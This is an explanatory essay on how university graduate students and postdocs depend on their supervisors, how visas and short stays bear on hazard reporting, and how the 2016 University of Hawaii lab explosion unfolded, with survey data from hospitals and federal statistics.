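# Graduate students and postdocs as a dependent and transient research workforce: effects on laboratory safety, and a comparison with AI labs

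## Who does the hands-on work in university laboratories, and on what terms?

University researchers in the experimental sciences work in small groups. A principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, heads each group, wins the grants that fund it and supervises its members. Most of the people who mix reagents, align lasers and look after animals are graduate students working towards a doctorate, or postdocs, who already have a doctorate and hold a fixed-term research post. They are early in their careers, rely on the PI for much more than a wage, and leave after a few years.

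This arrangement raises two safety concerns. Junior researchers who depend on one supervisor may keep quiet about a danger because complaining could harm them. And a group whose members keep leaving may lose practical know-how that nobody wrote down, such as which valve sticks. The companies that build frontier AI models also employ many young technical staff, so both concerns may apply to them too. How serious either concern is depends first on who these people are, who pays them and how long they stay.

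### Roles and reporting lines

In most experimental fields, graduate students work on the PI's project while studying for a degree. Many hold a research assistantship, which pays a stipend, and often tuition, in return for research. The title "research assistant" also covers recent graduates who take a laboratory job for a year or two, often before applying for a doctorate.

The postdoc originally offered researchers more freedom than it does now. In *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) trace the American postdoc to 1876, when Johns Hopkins University offered twenty fellowships to young men starting research careers and gave four of the fellowships to men with doctorates. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted a definition in 2007 that still describes a temporary period of "mentored, advanced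 training". In practice, Ginther and Rosenbloom write, most postdocs are now paid from a faculty member's research grant. Many have become low-paid laboratory staff, senior to the doctoral students but dependent on the PI for support.

Students, postdocs and technicians answer to the principal investigator (PI). The PI answers to a department head and a dean and, for the conduct of the project, to the funder. The university's environmental health and safety office normally reports to the central administration instead. Its staff train newcomers, inspect laboratories and record incidents, but they are in each laboratory only occasionally. The PI decides how the group works day to day, but is often in an office writing grant proposals while a fourth-year student shows a first-year how to run a reaction.

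### How many, and for how long

The best count comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the NSF's statistical office, which surveys all American institutions that grant research degrees in science, engineering and selected health fields. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) gives 312,148 doctoral students and 69,877 postdocs for autumn 2024, both records. Temporary visa holders made up 58.3% of the postdocs and 44.5% of the full-time doctoral students, and their right to stay in the country usually depends on their position.

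These totals include researchers outside laboratories, such as economists and mathematicians, and leave out technicians without a doctorate. About 163,500 of the 274,601 full-time doctoral students were in engineering, the physical sciences or the biological and biomedical sciences, where most of the physical hazards are. A headcount also does not measure hours at the bench, so these figures support but do not prove the claim that junior researchers do most of the hands-on work.

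Universities also employ researchers who have a doctorate but are neither postdocs nor faculty, including staff scientists who may stay for many years. There were 35,142 researchers in this group in 2024, or one for every eleven doctoral students and postdocs. The group grew by about 25% between 2017 and 2024, compared with 8% for postdocs, according to counts in NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026). This suggests that the workforce may not be growing steadily more temporary, at least among researchers with doctorates.

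People who earned a science or engineering doctorate in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from entering graduate school, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Doctorates appear to be shorter in Britain and Germany. *Scientists Take the Long Road*, an old poll of 215 readers of The Scientist, found an average of 3.5 years of postgraduate study in both countries, against 5.5 in the United States and Canada, but the poll is too small to show much more than the direction of the difference. A shorter doctorate would help safety in that the student spends fewer years under one supervisor, but harm it in that the group loses its trained people sooner.

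Estimates of how long postdocs stay vary more. *Postdoc Participation of Science, Engineering, and Health Doctorate Recipients* (Hoffer, Grigorian and Hedberg, 2008) put the median appointment at about two years, based on a 2006 survey. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, reports that a typical postdoc may now stay for six years. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a large health-sciences campus, postdocs who left in 2024 had spent a median of 2.8 years there, and the yearly median has stayed between 2.3 and 3.0 since 2011. Individual stays varied widely, with 39% of postdocs leaving within two years and about 18% staying for five or more. UCSF's departure records count only time at UCSF, so they understate the total time in temporary posts for scientists who had already done a postdoc elsewhere.

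Some universities cap the stay. MIT allows four years, according to SURPAS's *Postdocs at Stanford*, a comparison by Stanford's postdoc association.

In a group of five doctoral students who each stay 5.6 years and two postdocs who each stay 2.8, someone would leave about every seven or eight months. The newest member has usually never met the people who built the older equipment.

### Who pays

*STEM* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes direct from indirect funding. Researchers apply for direct funding themselves, for example through a fellowship. With indirect funding, the university receives a larger award, typically for a PI's project, and pays the researcher from it. Among federally supported researchers in 2021, 69% of full-time graduate researchers and 81% of postdocs were paid indirectly through grants.

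The shares are lower when all funding sources are counted. Research assistantships were the main support for 41.5% of full-time doctoral students in 2024, according to NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*. Teaching assistantships, which normally come from the department, were the main support for another 23.5%, and fellowships for 15.0%. Postdocs depend more on grants. NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health* reports that research grants were the main support for 61.9% of postdocs in 2023, and fellowships for only 9.2%. These shares vary widely by field.

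| Field | Full-time doctoral students on research assistantships, 2024 | Postdocs on research grants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Chemical and petroleum engineering | 63.0% | 73.8% |
| All engineering | 56.7% | 73.5% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 47.1% | 64.8% |
| Physical sciences | 42.3% | 72.6% |
| Health | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 17.8% | 37.3% |
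| All fields | 41.5% | 61.9% |

Reliance on grants is lightest in mathematics, which has almost no physical hazards, and heavy in engineering, where people work with solvents, furnaces and high voltages. The national averages therefore understate how many people in hazardous laboratories are paid from a PI's grant. Sources of support also differ by nationality. Among all who earned a doctorate in 2024, NCSES found that research assistantships, traineeships and similar posts were the main support of 48.9% of temporary visa holders and 29.3% of US citizens.

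Graduate researchers and postdocs earn too little to save much. GAO estimated that the median salary in academic year 2025 was about $36,000 for indirectly funded graduate researchers and $62,200 for indirectly funded postdocs, using data from 48 and 45 large research universities, respectively. American workers with a bachelor's degree earned a median of about $82,200 in 2024, and those with a doctorate $118,500.

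### What a PI controls

The PI's most visible power is over money, though that power is limited. The university sets the pay scale for people on grants, but the PI decides whether to include a particular person in next year's budget.

The PI also chooses the project, and can move a student from a promising problem to a dull one or end the line of work altogether. This control extends to bench space, instrument time, materials and the attention of experienced colleagues. The PI usually makes the final decision on who is listed as an author and in what order, and hiring committees look for first-author papers. A committee of several faculty members must formally approve a doctoral thesis, but the supervisor normally sits on it, often as chair, and few students try to defend a thesis that their supervisor considers unfinished.

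The need for a reference lasts longer than anything else on this list. For perhaps ten years, a scientist may need letters from a former PI to get the next postdoc, a faculty job and a first grant. People reviewing an application may wonder why that PI's letter is missing.

These powers differ in how easily others can check them. A dismissal creates records that others can review, and a committee can overrule a supervisor who blocks a sound thesis. A lukewarm recommendation letter is hard to detect or challenge, because the candidate rarely reads it and its author can always call it an honest opinion.

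### Dependence and transience

A junior researcher is dependent to the extent that losing one person's goodwill would hurt them, and transient if they stay only a short time. These conditions can occur separately, but they are often discussed as a single problem because a doctoral student on a research assistantship faces both.

Consider a technician with an open-ended contract who has worked for the same PI for twenty years on a succession of that PI's grants. Nobody in the building knows the equipment better, and there is nothing transient about the post. Yet if the PI stops putting the salary into the next proposal, the job may end, and skills so closely fitted to one laboratory may be hard to sell elsewhere. The technician is highly dependent. (Put the same person on the department's payroll, running a shared instrument room, and most of the dependence disappears.)

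A postdoc on a personal fellowship is in nearly the opposite position. The award pays the salary, and where its terms allow, the holder can take it to another group. This postdoc doesn't depend on the supervisor for pay, but still does for authorship and references, and will leave in two or three years either way. Fellows may also lack benefits that other researchers get. One person in the field told GAO that a university may give benefits to researchers it classes as employees and withhold them from those it classes as fellows.

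The distinction between dependence and transience matters because they would affect safety in different ways. If dependence keeps people from reporting hazards, a long-serving technician should be nearly as reluctant to report one as a student, and a postdoc with a fellowship should be more willing. If the problem is that laboratories lose know-how when people leave, the fellowship doesn't help, but the technician does much to solve it.

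### Fewer places to go since 2025

How much a researcher loses by falling out with a PI also depends on whether other positions are available, such as a place in a nearby group, a postdoc elsewhere, or a job outside universities. In autumn 2024, just before the federal government began to cancel research grants and shrink its science agencies, federal money was the main support of 33,582 postdocs, or 48.1% of the total, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*. A federal cut can therefore eliminate a postdoc's current position and the most likely replacement at the same time.

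The job market for new doctorates had weakened even before the recent cuts to research funding. Between 2023 and 2024, the share with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering, including by six percentage points in the physical sciences and five in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to NCSES. GAO cites a 2025 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that described cancelled funding, reduced agency budgets and universities that cut or suspended graduate admissions. It is still unclear how many places were lost nationally, because the 2024 census was taken too early to count them. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the NSF by 54% and the NIH by 10%, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the reductions, but Congress has the final say. Ginther and Rosenbloom think that the United States may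 have passed "peak postdoc" for the foreseeable future.

GAO surveyed 72 graduate researchers and postdocs between March and May 2025. Twelve said that funding stability had made them less likely to take a federally funded position, and 25 said it had made them less likely to stay in one. The sample is too small to represent the whole workforce, but the answers are consistent with the rest of the evidence.

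Fewer openings make a PI's goodwill more valuable, so dependence has very probably increased. The effect on transience is less clear. When faculty jobs grew scarce in the 1970s, almost 40% of those who earned chemistry and physics doctorates in fiscal 1972 reported prolonging a postdoc because they could not find other work, according to a National Research Council study that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite. If that happened again, experienced researchers would stay in the laboratory longer, under the same supervisor. But this time postdoc funding itself is at risk, and some people will have no post to prolong. One of GAO's respondents lost funding in the middle of a programme and began applying for jobs abroad.

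## How does dependence on one supervisor discourage hazard reports?

A junior researcher who reports a hazard can lose the PI's goodwill, because the report may halt an experiment for a week, use up money the PI meant for something else, or imply that the PI designed the experiment badly. Reporting a hazard here means telling someone with the power to act about a danger, whether or not it has hurt anyone, so both a remark in a weekly meeting and a form sent to the safety office count.

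### From noticing a hazard to getting a response

Someone has to notice a hazard before they can report it. Dependence on the PI matters little at this point, because a student who doesn't know that a metal tank needs an earth connection won't report a missing one. The PI still has some influence, because newcomers learn what is normal from the PI and from people the PI trained. If the whole group has put up with small electric shocks from a piece of equipment for months, a new member may consider them a nuisance rather than a hazard.

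The researcher then judges whether the problem is worth raising, knowing that the PI controls their pay, references and graduation. Retaliation, meaning any penalty for reporting, can be as mild as a lukewarm reference letter or another six months of experiments before the thesis. Most PIs would probably never do this deliberately, but the researcher has to decide whether to report before knowing how the PI will react, and may not want to take the risk.

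The researcher must then decide whom to tell. The PI is the natural choice because the PI knows the experiment and controls the money for a new valve. The main alternative inside the university is the safety office, but going there first can look like an accusation against the PI. Reporting anonymously doesn't help much in a group of six, where perhaps two people used the equipment that week.

Researchers who do speak up can still soften the message. Someone who needs the PI's goodwill will tend to ask "Should we look at the regulator at some point?" rather than say "The regulator is unsafe and I've stopped using it," which would force the PI to make a decision. A busy PI can say yes to the question and forget about it, and may not realise afterwards that anyone reported a hazard.

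The PI then decides whether to stop the work, buy a part, ask an expert or carry on, but also needs the results for a paper or a grant renewal. A dismissive answer discourages the next report, because the researcher has learned that speaking up achieves little.

### When silence pays

A sensible person might keep quiet about a danger if reporting it would harm them more than it would help them, even if the group would be better off with the danger fixed. Suppose that six people share a room with a faulty piece of equipment. Over the next year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that would do 1,000 units of harm, which is an expected loss of 1 unit per person. A report would halve the risk, saving each person 0.5 units and the group 3 units.

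The person who makes the report also runs a 2% risk of losing a reference worth 100 units, an expected loss of 2 units. The report gains them only 0.5 units, so they can expect to end up 1.5 units worse off. The other five gain 2.5 units between them and risk nothing. The group therefore gains 1 unit overall, but a researcher who considers only their own interests stays silent.

In general, reporting pays for the individual when

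h × L × r > q × C

where h is the chance of injury, L is the harm it would do, r is the fraction by which a report cuts the risk, q is the chance of retaliation and C is what the retaliation would cost. The size of the group doesn't appear. A hazard that threatens sixty people gives the reporter no more selfish reason to speak than one that threatens six, although the gain to the group is ten times as large.

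The numbers are invented, and changing some of them reverses the result.

| Change to the example | Reporter's gain | Reporter's expected cost | Does reporting pay for the individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| The report removes the hazard completely | 1 | 2 | No |
| The PI acts on only one report in four | 0.125 | 2 | No |
| The chance of injury is 1 in 200 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
| The hazard lasts five years and so does the reporter's stay | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
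| The chance of losing the reference is 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |

Whether the calculation favors reporting or silence depends mostly on how the risk of retaliation compares with the risk of injury. In the original example, a lost reference is twenty times as likely as an injury but only a tenth as bad. A weak job market or a visa tied to the job makes retaliation more harmful, which favors silence even more.

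Length of stay also affects the incentive to report. A first-year student who will work beside the equipment for five years gains much more from a repair than a postdoc who leaves next summer, but both need the supervisor's recommendation letter. A postdoc in their final year therefore has the weakest selfish reason to report a hazard, though they may well know the equipment best.

People are rarely as selfish as the example assumes. A researcher who counts harm to each colleague as 60% as bad as harm to themselves would have equal reason to report and to keep quiet, and one who cares more than that would report. Some PIs think better of a student who catches a problem, in which case reporting would help the student. The example also uses the true chance of injury, but researchers have to guess it. Someone who mistakes a 1 in 10 chance of injury for 1 in 1,000 underestimates the value of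 a report by a factor of 100, and will keep quiet even under a kind PI.

If the example is roughly right, dependence should suppress reports of small or doubtful dangers much more than reports of obvious ones. Few people would keep quiet about a fire to protect a reference. The events most likely to go unreported are odd noises, minor shocks and near misses (events that could have caused injury or damage but did not).

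### Trainee doctors and their seniors

Some evidence on whether juniors withhold reports comes from hospitals. Residents, as trainee doctors are called in the United States, work under senior physicians who assess them and whose recommendations they need. Anderson, Stephens and colleagues surveyed residents and senior surgeons in general surgery and urology at the University of Kentucky for *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (2024). Only 39 of the 116 people invited gave usable answers, 15 of them residents and 24 seniors.

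| Answer | Residents | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree that staff feel comfortable speaking up when someone in authority does something unsafe | 60% | 42% |
| Agree that people in authority are open to safety concerns | 20% | 67% |
| Agree that a report feels aimed at the person, not the problem | 67% | 67% |
| Say that near misses go unreported or get reported only sometimes | 80% | 57% |
| Filed at least one incident report in the past year | 46% | 29% |

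Seniors and residents differed most on whether people in authority are open to safety concerns. Two-thirds of the seniors thought they were, but only three of the fifteen residents agreed. Seniors may sincerely believe that they are open to concerns because the people who find them unreceptive don't tell them. A PI who says that students would always come forward could be making the same mistake.

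The residents were nevertheless more likely than the seniors to have filed a report. With so few people the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't fit the simple view that dependence stops juniors from reporting. Fear of seniors may discourage only reports that involve a senior's conduct, and many of the incidents residents report don't. Both groups were equally likely to feel that filing a report means accusing someone. Seniors have much less to fear from a bad reference, so something other than dependence must explain that feeling, at least among seniors.

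A much larger survey suggests that some trainees do not report incidents because they do not know how. *Incident reporting among physicians‐in‐training in Japan* (Kurihara, Nagao and Tokuda, 2021) analysed 6,164 replies to three questions attached to a national training examination in January 2020. In the previous year, 44% of the trainees had filed no incident report. Many did not know how to file one, but the paper is inconsistent about the share. The abstract gives 40.6% and the results give 56%, while the discussion treats 56% as the share who did know. On any of these figures, at least 40% could not have used the system even if they had wanted to. Lectures had not solved the problem, since about 78% of the trainees had attended one on patient safety.

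The Japanese questionnaire had no questions about fear, so its results cannot show that not knowing how to report matters more than dependence on a supervisor. Dependence can also contribute to that lack of knowledge, since a trainee who expects trouble from reporting has little reason to learn how.

Neither result applies directly to laboratories. A resident usually works under several seniors, while a doctoral student often has one supervisor for five years or more, so the pressure on a student may be greater. But researchers have a stronger selfish reason to speak, because the dangers they report threaten themselves and the people beside them, whereas doctors report dangers to patients. The difference in perception between seniors and juniors is the finding most likely to apply to laboratories, because it doesn't depend on how a hospital organises its reporting.

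A lack of feedback may discourage reporting as much as fear does. About two-thirds of both groups in Kentucky said they heard too little about what had changed after a report. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ngo and others in which a doctor answered each physician's report within a week and explained what had happened as a result. Physicians' share of the hospital's incident reports doubled.

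### The University of Hawaii explosion

On 16 March 2016, Thea Ekins-Coward, a British postdoc at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, lost her right arm when a gas tank exploded in a university laboratory. She had told her PI about warning signs more than once. The fullest account is the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016), by four outside investigators hired by the university.

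The laboratory grew bacteria that feed on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide and produce a raw material for bioplastics. Normally the gases flowed through the culture continuously and mixed only briefly. Ekins-Coward joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas. The PI originally planned to keep the oxygen in a separate line. Some time after she arrived, the team decided to combine all three gases in one 50-litre tank, which gave a steadier supply but put a large volume of explosive gas under pressure. The manufacturer sold the tank for compressed air, and its instructions warned against storing flammable gases in it. Under the conditions most favourable to ignition, hydrogen needs only 0.02 millijoules to ignite, which a spark too weak to feel can supply.

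Before the PI took Ekins-Coward on, he asked her in writing about her safety responsibilities in earlier jobs, which the investigators called a good but uncommon practice. She had trained in Britain, where researchers routinely write a hazard assessment when planning an experiment. In notes for a meeting on 21 October 2015, she raised the main danger, an explosion. She wrote that, according to several papers, oxygen should stay below an explosion limit of 4.0–6.9%, and asked, "Is this something we need to consider?" She also asked whether a mixture that was safe on a small scale would be safe on a larger one, whether she needed a flameproof coat, and whether the laboratory had any standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written instructions for doing a task safely.

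The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later meeting notes or notebooks. The PI may have answered aloud, since they met every week. She may also have stopped asking because asking had not helped, or because she had come to see the gas mixture as her colleagues did, as something the laboratory had handled for years.

Two people from outside the group came near the tank before it exploded. An instrument technician replaced its cracked seals, assuming that it would hold air. He told investigators that he knew hydrogen tanks had special requirements and that he would have refused the job if he had known about the hydrogen. A university safety inspector visited in January 2016, when the tank was already in the room, and recorded only problems with paperwork. Nobody asked about the tank, in which the laboratory mixed hydrogen and oxygen. The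 laboratory passed partly because it stored its cylinders of the two gases 6 metres apart, according to a Chemical & Engineering News article reprinted in UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*.

Between the beginning of February and 16 March, Ekins-Coward filled the tank eleven times. During those weeks she told the PI that she was getting electric shocks when she touched it. He told her not to worry, according to her interview with fire department investigators, which is described in *Static electricity caused Hawaii lab explosion* (Bussewitz, 2016). The UC investigators could not interview her, because she declined contact while in hospital and soon afterwards went home to Britain. In their second volume, the PI and another postdoc say that the PI had recommended wearing gloves at all times to prevent static discharge, but that the researchers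 didn't do so regularly. Both accounts may be true. The work continued without an earth connection for either her or the tank.

On 15 March she pressed the on/off button of a digital pressure gauge on a smaller vessel, which held the same kind of gas mixture, and heard a cracking sound. The pressure dropped at once. When she opened the vessel, she smelled burning and found the culture dishes cracked and discoloured. She was plainly alarmed, and told the PI and the other postdoc. The PI strongly advised her not to use that vessel again. (The investigators later found it in an incubator, pressurised and holding bacterial cultures, so somebody had apparently refilled it.)

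The large tank had the same model of gauge. The next day, after filling the tank for the eleventh time, Ekins-Coward pressed the button on that gauge, and the tank detonated. The explosion also burned her face, scratched her cornea and temporarily deafened her.

### What the investigators found

The Honolulu Fire Department blamed a spark from the gauge. After commissioning laboratory tests of an identical tank and gauge, the UC investigators concluded that static electricity had most likely discharged through the gauge when Ekins-Coward touched it. They thought the exact spark mattered little. With so much explosive gas and so many ways to ignite it, they wrote, a detonation "was bound to occur".

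The UC Center for Laboratory Safety thought the near miss on 15 March should have stopped all work with the gas mixture. The three researchers in the laboratory knew that hydrogen and oxygen were dangerous together, but they treated the event as peculiar to one vessel. The investigators attributed this to familiarity, since people who choose to work with a hazard and handle it every day come to see it as less risky. They also criticised the university for shallow inspections and for having no formal risk assessment for explosive gases. They did not conclude that fear of the PI had kept anyone quiet.

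That finding deserves weight, but the investigators were poorly placed to detect fear. They couldn't ask the injured postdoc why she carried on, and the only people they interviewed about her conversations were the PI and a colleague who worked for him. They did allow for the possibility that fear played a part, advising that anyone from an undergraduate to the PI should have the power to stop work after a near miss and that nobody should face punishment for reporting one.

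Two safety representatives at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory with more than a thousand summer students, linked the case more directly to dependence. In their June 2016 slides, *University of Hawaii Laboratory Explosion*, prepared before the UC findings came out, Hanson and Spencer (2016) asked what a student who feels unsafe should do if an adviser says to proceed. They listed recommendation letters and the pressure to produce results in a short stay among the "power dynamics" that students face. This is the informed opinion of people who work with students, and it is not evidence of what Ekins-Coward was thinking.

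The case shows that a junior researcher can notice a hazard and tell the PI, and still not get it fixed. Ekins-Coward reported both the shocks and the cracking sound despite her dependence on the PI. That dependence may have made it harder for her to reject the PI's answer and take the problem to someone else, but she gave no public explanation of why she went back to the tank.

The PI who heard her reports had helped design the experiment and wanted it to work. He had a conflict of interest, but nothing in the investigation shows that he understood the danger and chose the data over her safety. A PI who sees no danger responds to a report much like one who sees it but is in a hurry, and a second listener could have helped in either case. The UC investigators thought the accident probably would not have happened if other members of the institute had reviewed the experiment. Reporting channels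 that reach someone other than the PI would therefore be useful even if every PI were honest and well-meaning.

One accident cannot show how often hazard reports fail in this way. Investigators write about explosions, but rarely about cases where a PI listened to a warning and ordered a new gauge. They also seldom learn of hazards that nobody reported and that never hurt anyone.

### The fine and the lawsuit

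Hawaii's occupational safety agency cited the university for 15 violations and proposed a fine of $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*. The agency said the university had failed to provide a safe workplace. In October 2016, the agency cut the violations to nine and the fine to $69,300 because the university had acted promptly after the blast, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *State agrees to reduced violations, fines in UH lab explosion*. The explosion did about $716,000 of damage to the building alone.

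Ekins-Coward sued in 2017, claiming that the university had given her too little training in the safe use of compressed gas. The university replied that she was an employee under workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme that limits what an injured worker can recover and generally rules out a lawsuit. WorkCompCentral's *Postdoctoral Fellow Disputes Comp as Remedy for Lab Explosion* reports that a trial judge initially held that the state labour department had sole authority over the claim. Her lawyers later won a ruling that she was not an employee. The university had paid her a stipend but had required her to sign documents confirming that she did not work for it.

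The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals' *Ekins-Coward vs. University of Hawaii* (2024) shows that the university appealed the compensation case, then filed an agreement in November 2024 to drop the appeal. A settlement of £5 million, or about $6.7 million, became public in June 2025. According to a press release from Ekins-Coward's lawyers, reprinted in Hawai'i Free Press' *UH Grad Student $6.7M Settlement in 2016 Lab Explosion* (2025), the university denied liability and blamed her for using unsafe equipment, but the lawyers showed that the university had approved the equipment. This is one side's account, and a settlement doesn't decide who was right, but it took her nine years from the injury to reach one.

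### Other reasons why reports fail

The Hawaii case has simpler explanations than dependence, and the strongest is that the hazard looked minor. Static shocks are common, and other people in the building had been getting them since February. The PI himself missed the danger, and so did the safety inspector, who didn't need a reference from him. This explanation fits the cracking sound less well, because the sound alarmed Ekins-Coward but led only to advice about one vessel.

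Embarrassment is harder to separate from fear, because both make people reluctant to draw attention to themselves, but the two should affect different reports. A researcher who skipped the gloves or overfilled the tank may be ashamed to say so even to a friendly colleague with no power over them. Fear of the PI should discourage reports most when the hazard comes from the PI's own design or budget, and very little when the hazard is, say, a broken fire door. The Kentucky survey suggests that both discourage reports, since seniors and residents felt equally that reporting means accusing a person, but residents were more doubtful that staff could challenge authority. Laboratory surveys in which researchers give their reasons directly are a better test.

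Before the explosion in Hawaii, Ekins-Coward knew whom to tell and told him. But the university had no process for sending near misses promptly to the safety office or a committee, and the investigators recommended that it create one. The problem was therefore more the university's procedure than her knowledge of it. Not knowing where to send a report may matter much more for a first-year student in a large department, or for the Japanese trainees.

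Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University who had no part in the investigation, told Chemistry World that the PI had been negligent, because ignoring a reported problem is worse than failing to foresee one. He also said that universities expect too much of one person when they ask PIs to teach, raise money and publish while keeping the laboratory safe. An overloaded PI would give a hurried answer to anyone who reported a hazard, including a tenured colleague, so making students less dependent would not by itself improve the answer. But a tenured colleague who disliked the answer could refuse to work with the tank without losing their job.

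## What does a visa add to dependence on a supervisor?

A postdoc on a temporary visa who refuses to work with a dangerous tank may lose the job and, some weeks later, the right to live in the country. More than half of postdocs in the United States hold temporary visas. How much a visa adds to dependence on the PI varies by type, because some visas give people much more time and freedom to find another post than others.

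### What each status requires

Most foreign researchers in American university laboratories hold one of four visa statuses: F-1 for students, J-1 for exchange visitors, H-1B for workers in jobs that require a degree, and O-1 for people who meet the legal standard of "extraordinary ability."

A doctoral student on F-1 can stay for as long as the degree takes, provided they remain enrolled full-time and make normal progress. The status depends on the course of study, so a student who moves to another PI at the same university keeps it. Losing a research assistantship does not break immigration rules, but the student then needs another source of income, and F-1 rules severely limit off-campus work.

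After graduating, F-1 students can work in their field for 12 months, and science and engineering graduates can apply for 24 more. They can change employers during this period without a new visa petition. They lose their F-1 status if they spend more than 90 days unemployed in the first year, or 150 days over all three years.

Many postdocs from abroad hold a J-1 visa. Their "sponsor" is normally the university, which the State Department authorises to run an exchange programme. The university issues a form, the DS-2019, that gives the end date of the stay, and a research scholar can stay for up to five years in total. If the scholar wants to move to another university, the new one must obtain the current sponsor's written release, under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Transfer of program*. The scholar must also stay in the same category and pursue the same objective, according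 to Washington State University's *Program Transfer for J-1 Scholars*. No gap is allowed between the two posts, according to University of Rhode Island's *J-1 Professor and Scholar SEVIS Transfer*. A transfer doesn't restart the five-year limit.

An H-1B employer petitions the government for a particular worker in a particular job. If the job ends, the worker can stay for up to 60 days or until the approved period runs out, whichever comes first, according to National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants*. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, notes that the worker gets only one such period per approval and can't work during it, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse it. But a worker who finds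 a new employer in time can generally start as soon as the immigration agency, USCIS, receives the new petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. O-1 holders get the same 60 days but have to wait for approval before starting.

| Status | What the stay depends on | Time to leave | Moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1, studying | Full-time enrolment | 60 days after finishing, 15 after an approved withdrawal, none after dropping out without approval | New PI: no change of status. New university: transfer of the student's record |
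| F-1, working after the degree | A job in the field of the degree | 60 days after the work permission ends | New employer allowed, within the limits on unemployment |
| J-1 research scholar | The sponsor's exchange programme | 30 days after the programme ends, none if the sponsor terminates it for a violation | Written release from the current sponsor, same objective, no gap |
| H-1B | The job in the employer's petition | Up to 60 days, at the government's discretion | New petition, and work can start once USCIS receives it |
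| O-1 | The work in the petition | Up to 60 days, at the government's discretion | New petition, and work can start once USCIS approves it |

The J-1 is the most restrictive of the four. It has the shortest departure period and is the only one that requires the old institution's consent to a move.

### Reporting a hazard in month ten

Suppose a chemist has a J-1 visa and a one-year contract, which the university will renew if her PI asks it to. Her DS-2019 expires with the contract. In month ten, she notices that a pressure vessel has no working relief valve, and that replacing it would stop the group's main experiment for several weeks. The PI is about to decide on next year's budget, and could let her contract lapse without accusing her of anything by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the grant is tight this year.

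If the PI doesn't renew, she can work until the end of month twelve and then has 30 days to leave. To stay on a J-1, she needs a new post in the same line of research that starts as soon as the old one ends. At the University of Hawaii at Manoa, where the 2016 explosion happened, the scholar and the "faculty sponsor" fill in the transfer request together and attach the new institution's invitation letter. According to the university's *Ending J-1 Sponsorship*, they should start at least 45 days before the move. Under the same procedure, the chemist would need help from the PI she had just annoyed, and she would have between 16 and 46 days to find a new job, depending on when in month ten she spoke up. Academic searches rarely go that fast.

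She could try to switch to an H-1B instead. But some J-1 holders must first spend two years in their home country unless the government waives the requirement. Applying for a waiver is also risky, because a scholar can no longer transfer once the State Department has recommended the waiver, according to Temple University's *J-1 Scholar SEVIS Record Transfers*.

An American on the same contract could lose the job in the same way and for the same reason, but could then move in with a friend, take temporary work and keep applying for six months. The visa therefore makes retaliation more harmful to the researcher, but no more likely. In the invented example in the previous section, reporting was worthwhile only if the chance of injury was above 1 in 250. If having to leave the country raises the harm from retaliation from 100 units to 400, that threshold rises to about 1 in 60.

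The chemist also has a reason to wait, because the same report will put much less at risk once she has signed next year's contract and the university has extended her DS-2019. A visa may therefore delay reports more often than it prevents them, although two more months beside a vessel without a relief valve is still dangerous.

### The university is the sponsor, not the PI

A PI cannot cancel anybody's visa. The university signs the H-1B petition and the DS-2019, its international office keeps the records, and a dismissal normally goes through human resources. Many visa holders can also move to another position. Universities could reduce fear with little effort by telling visa holders that a supervisor cannot have them deported with a phone call.

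This reply is strongest for doctoral students, who can change supervisors without affecting their immigration status. It is fairly strong for H-1B holders, especially when another group in the same department wants them, because their employer stays the same. The university may have to amend the petition if the new duties differ a lot, but it doesn't need the old PI's approval.

University sponsorship gives the least protection to a J-1 postdoc on a short contract. The university sponsors the visa only while the postdoc has a job, and if the PI lets the contract lapse, there is no decision for the university to review. The postdoc has a legal right to transfer, but it helps little if they can't find another PI with money in time, and since 2025 fewer PIs have had money to spare.

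Researchers who misunderstand the visa rules can also fear losing their jobs more than the law gives them reason to. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, a page the agency has since archived as out of date, warned that laid-off workers may "wrongly assume that they have no option but to leave" within 60 days. Some can apply for another status, for example.

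A government can separate the visa from the job, as Britain does for some researchers. Britain's Skilled Worker visa works much like an H-1B. When an employer reports that the job has ended, the Home Office normally cuts the visa to 60 days, and a new employer must sponsor a new application. But many researchers qualify for a Global Talent visa, for instance through a recognised fellowship or a post on an approved research grant. This visa has no sponsor, lasts up to five years at a time, and lets the holder change employers without asking the government. Two postdocs on identical contracts in the same laboratory can therefore face quite different consequences if they fall out with their PI, although both still need a reference.

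### Evidence on mobility and complaints

No published study appears to have directly tested whether visa status affects hazard reporting in laboratories. Existing research covers parts of the argument, mostly in other workplaces.

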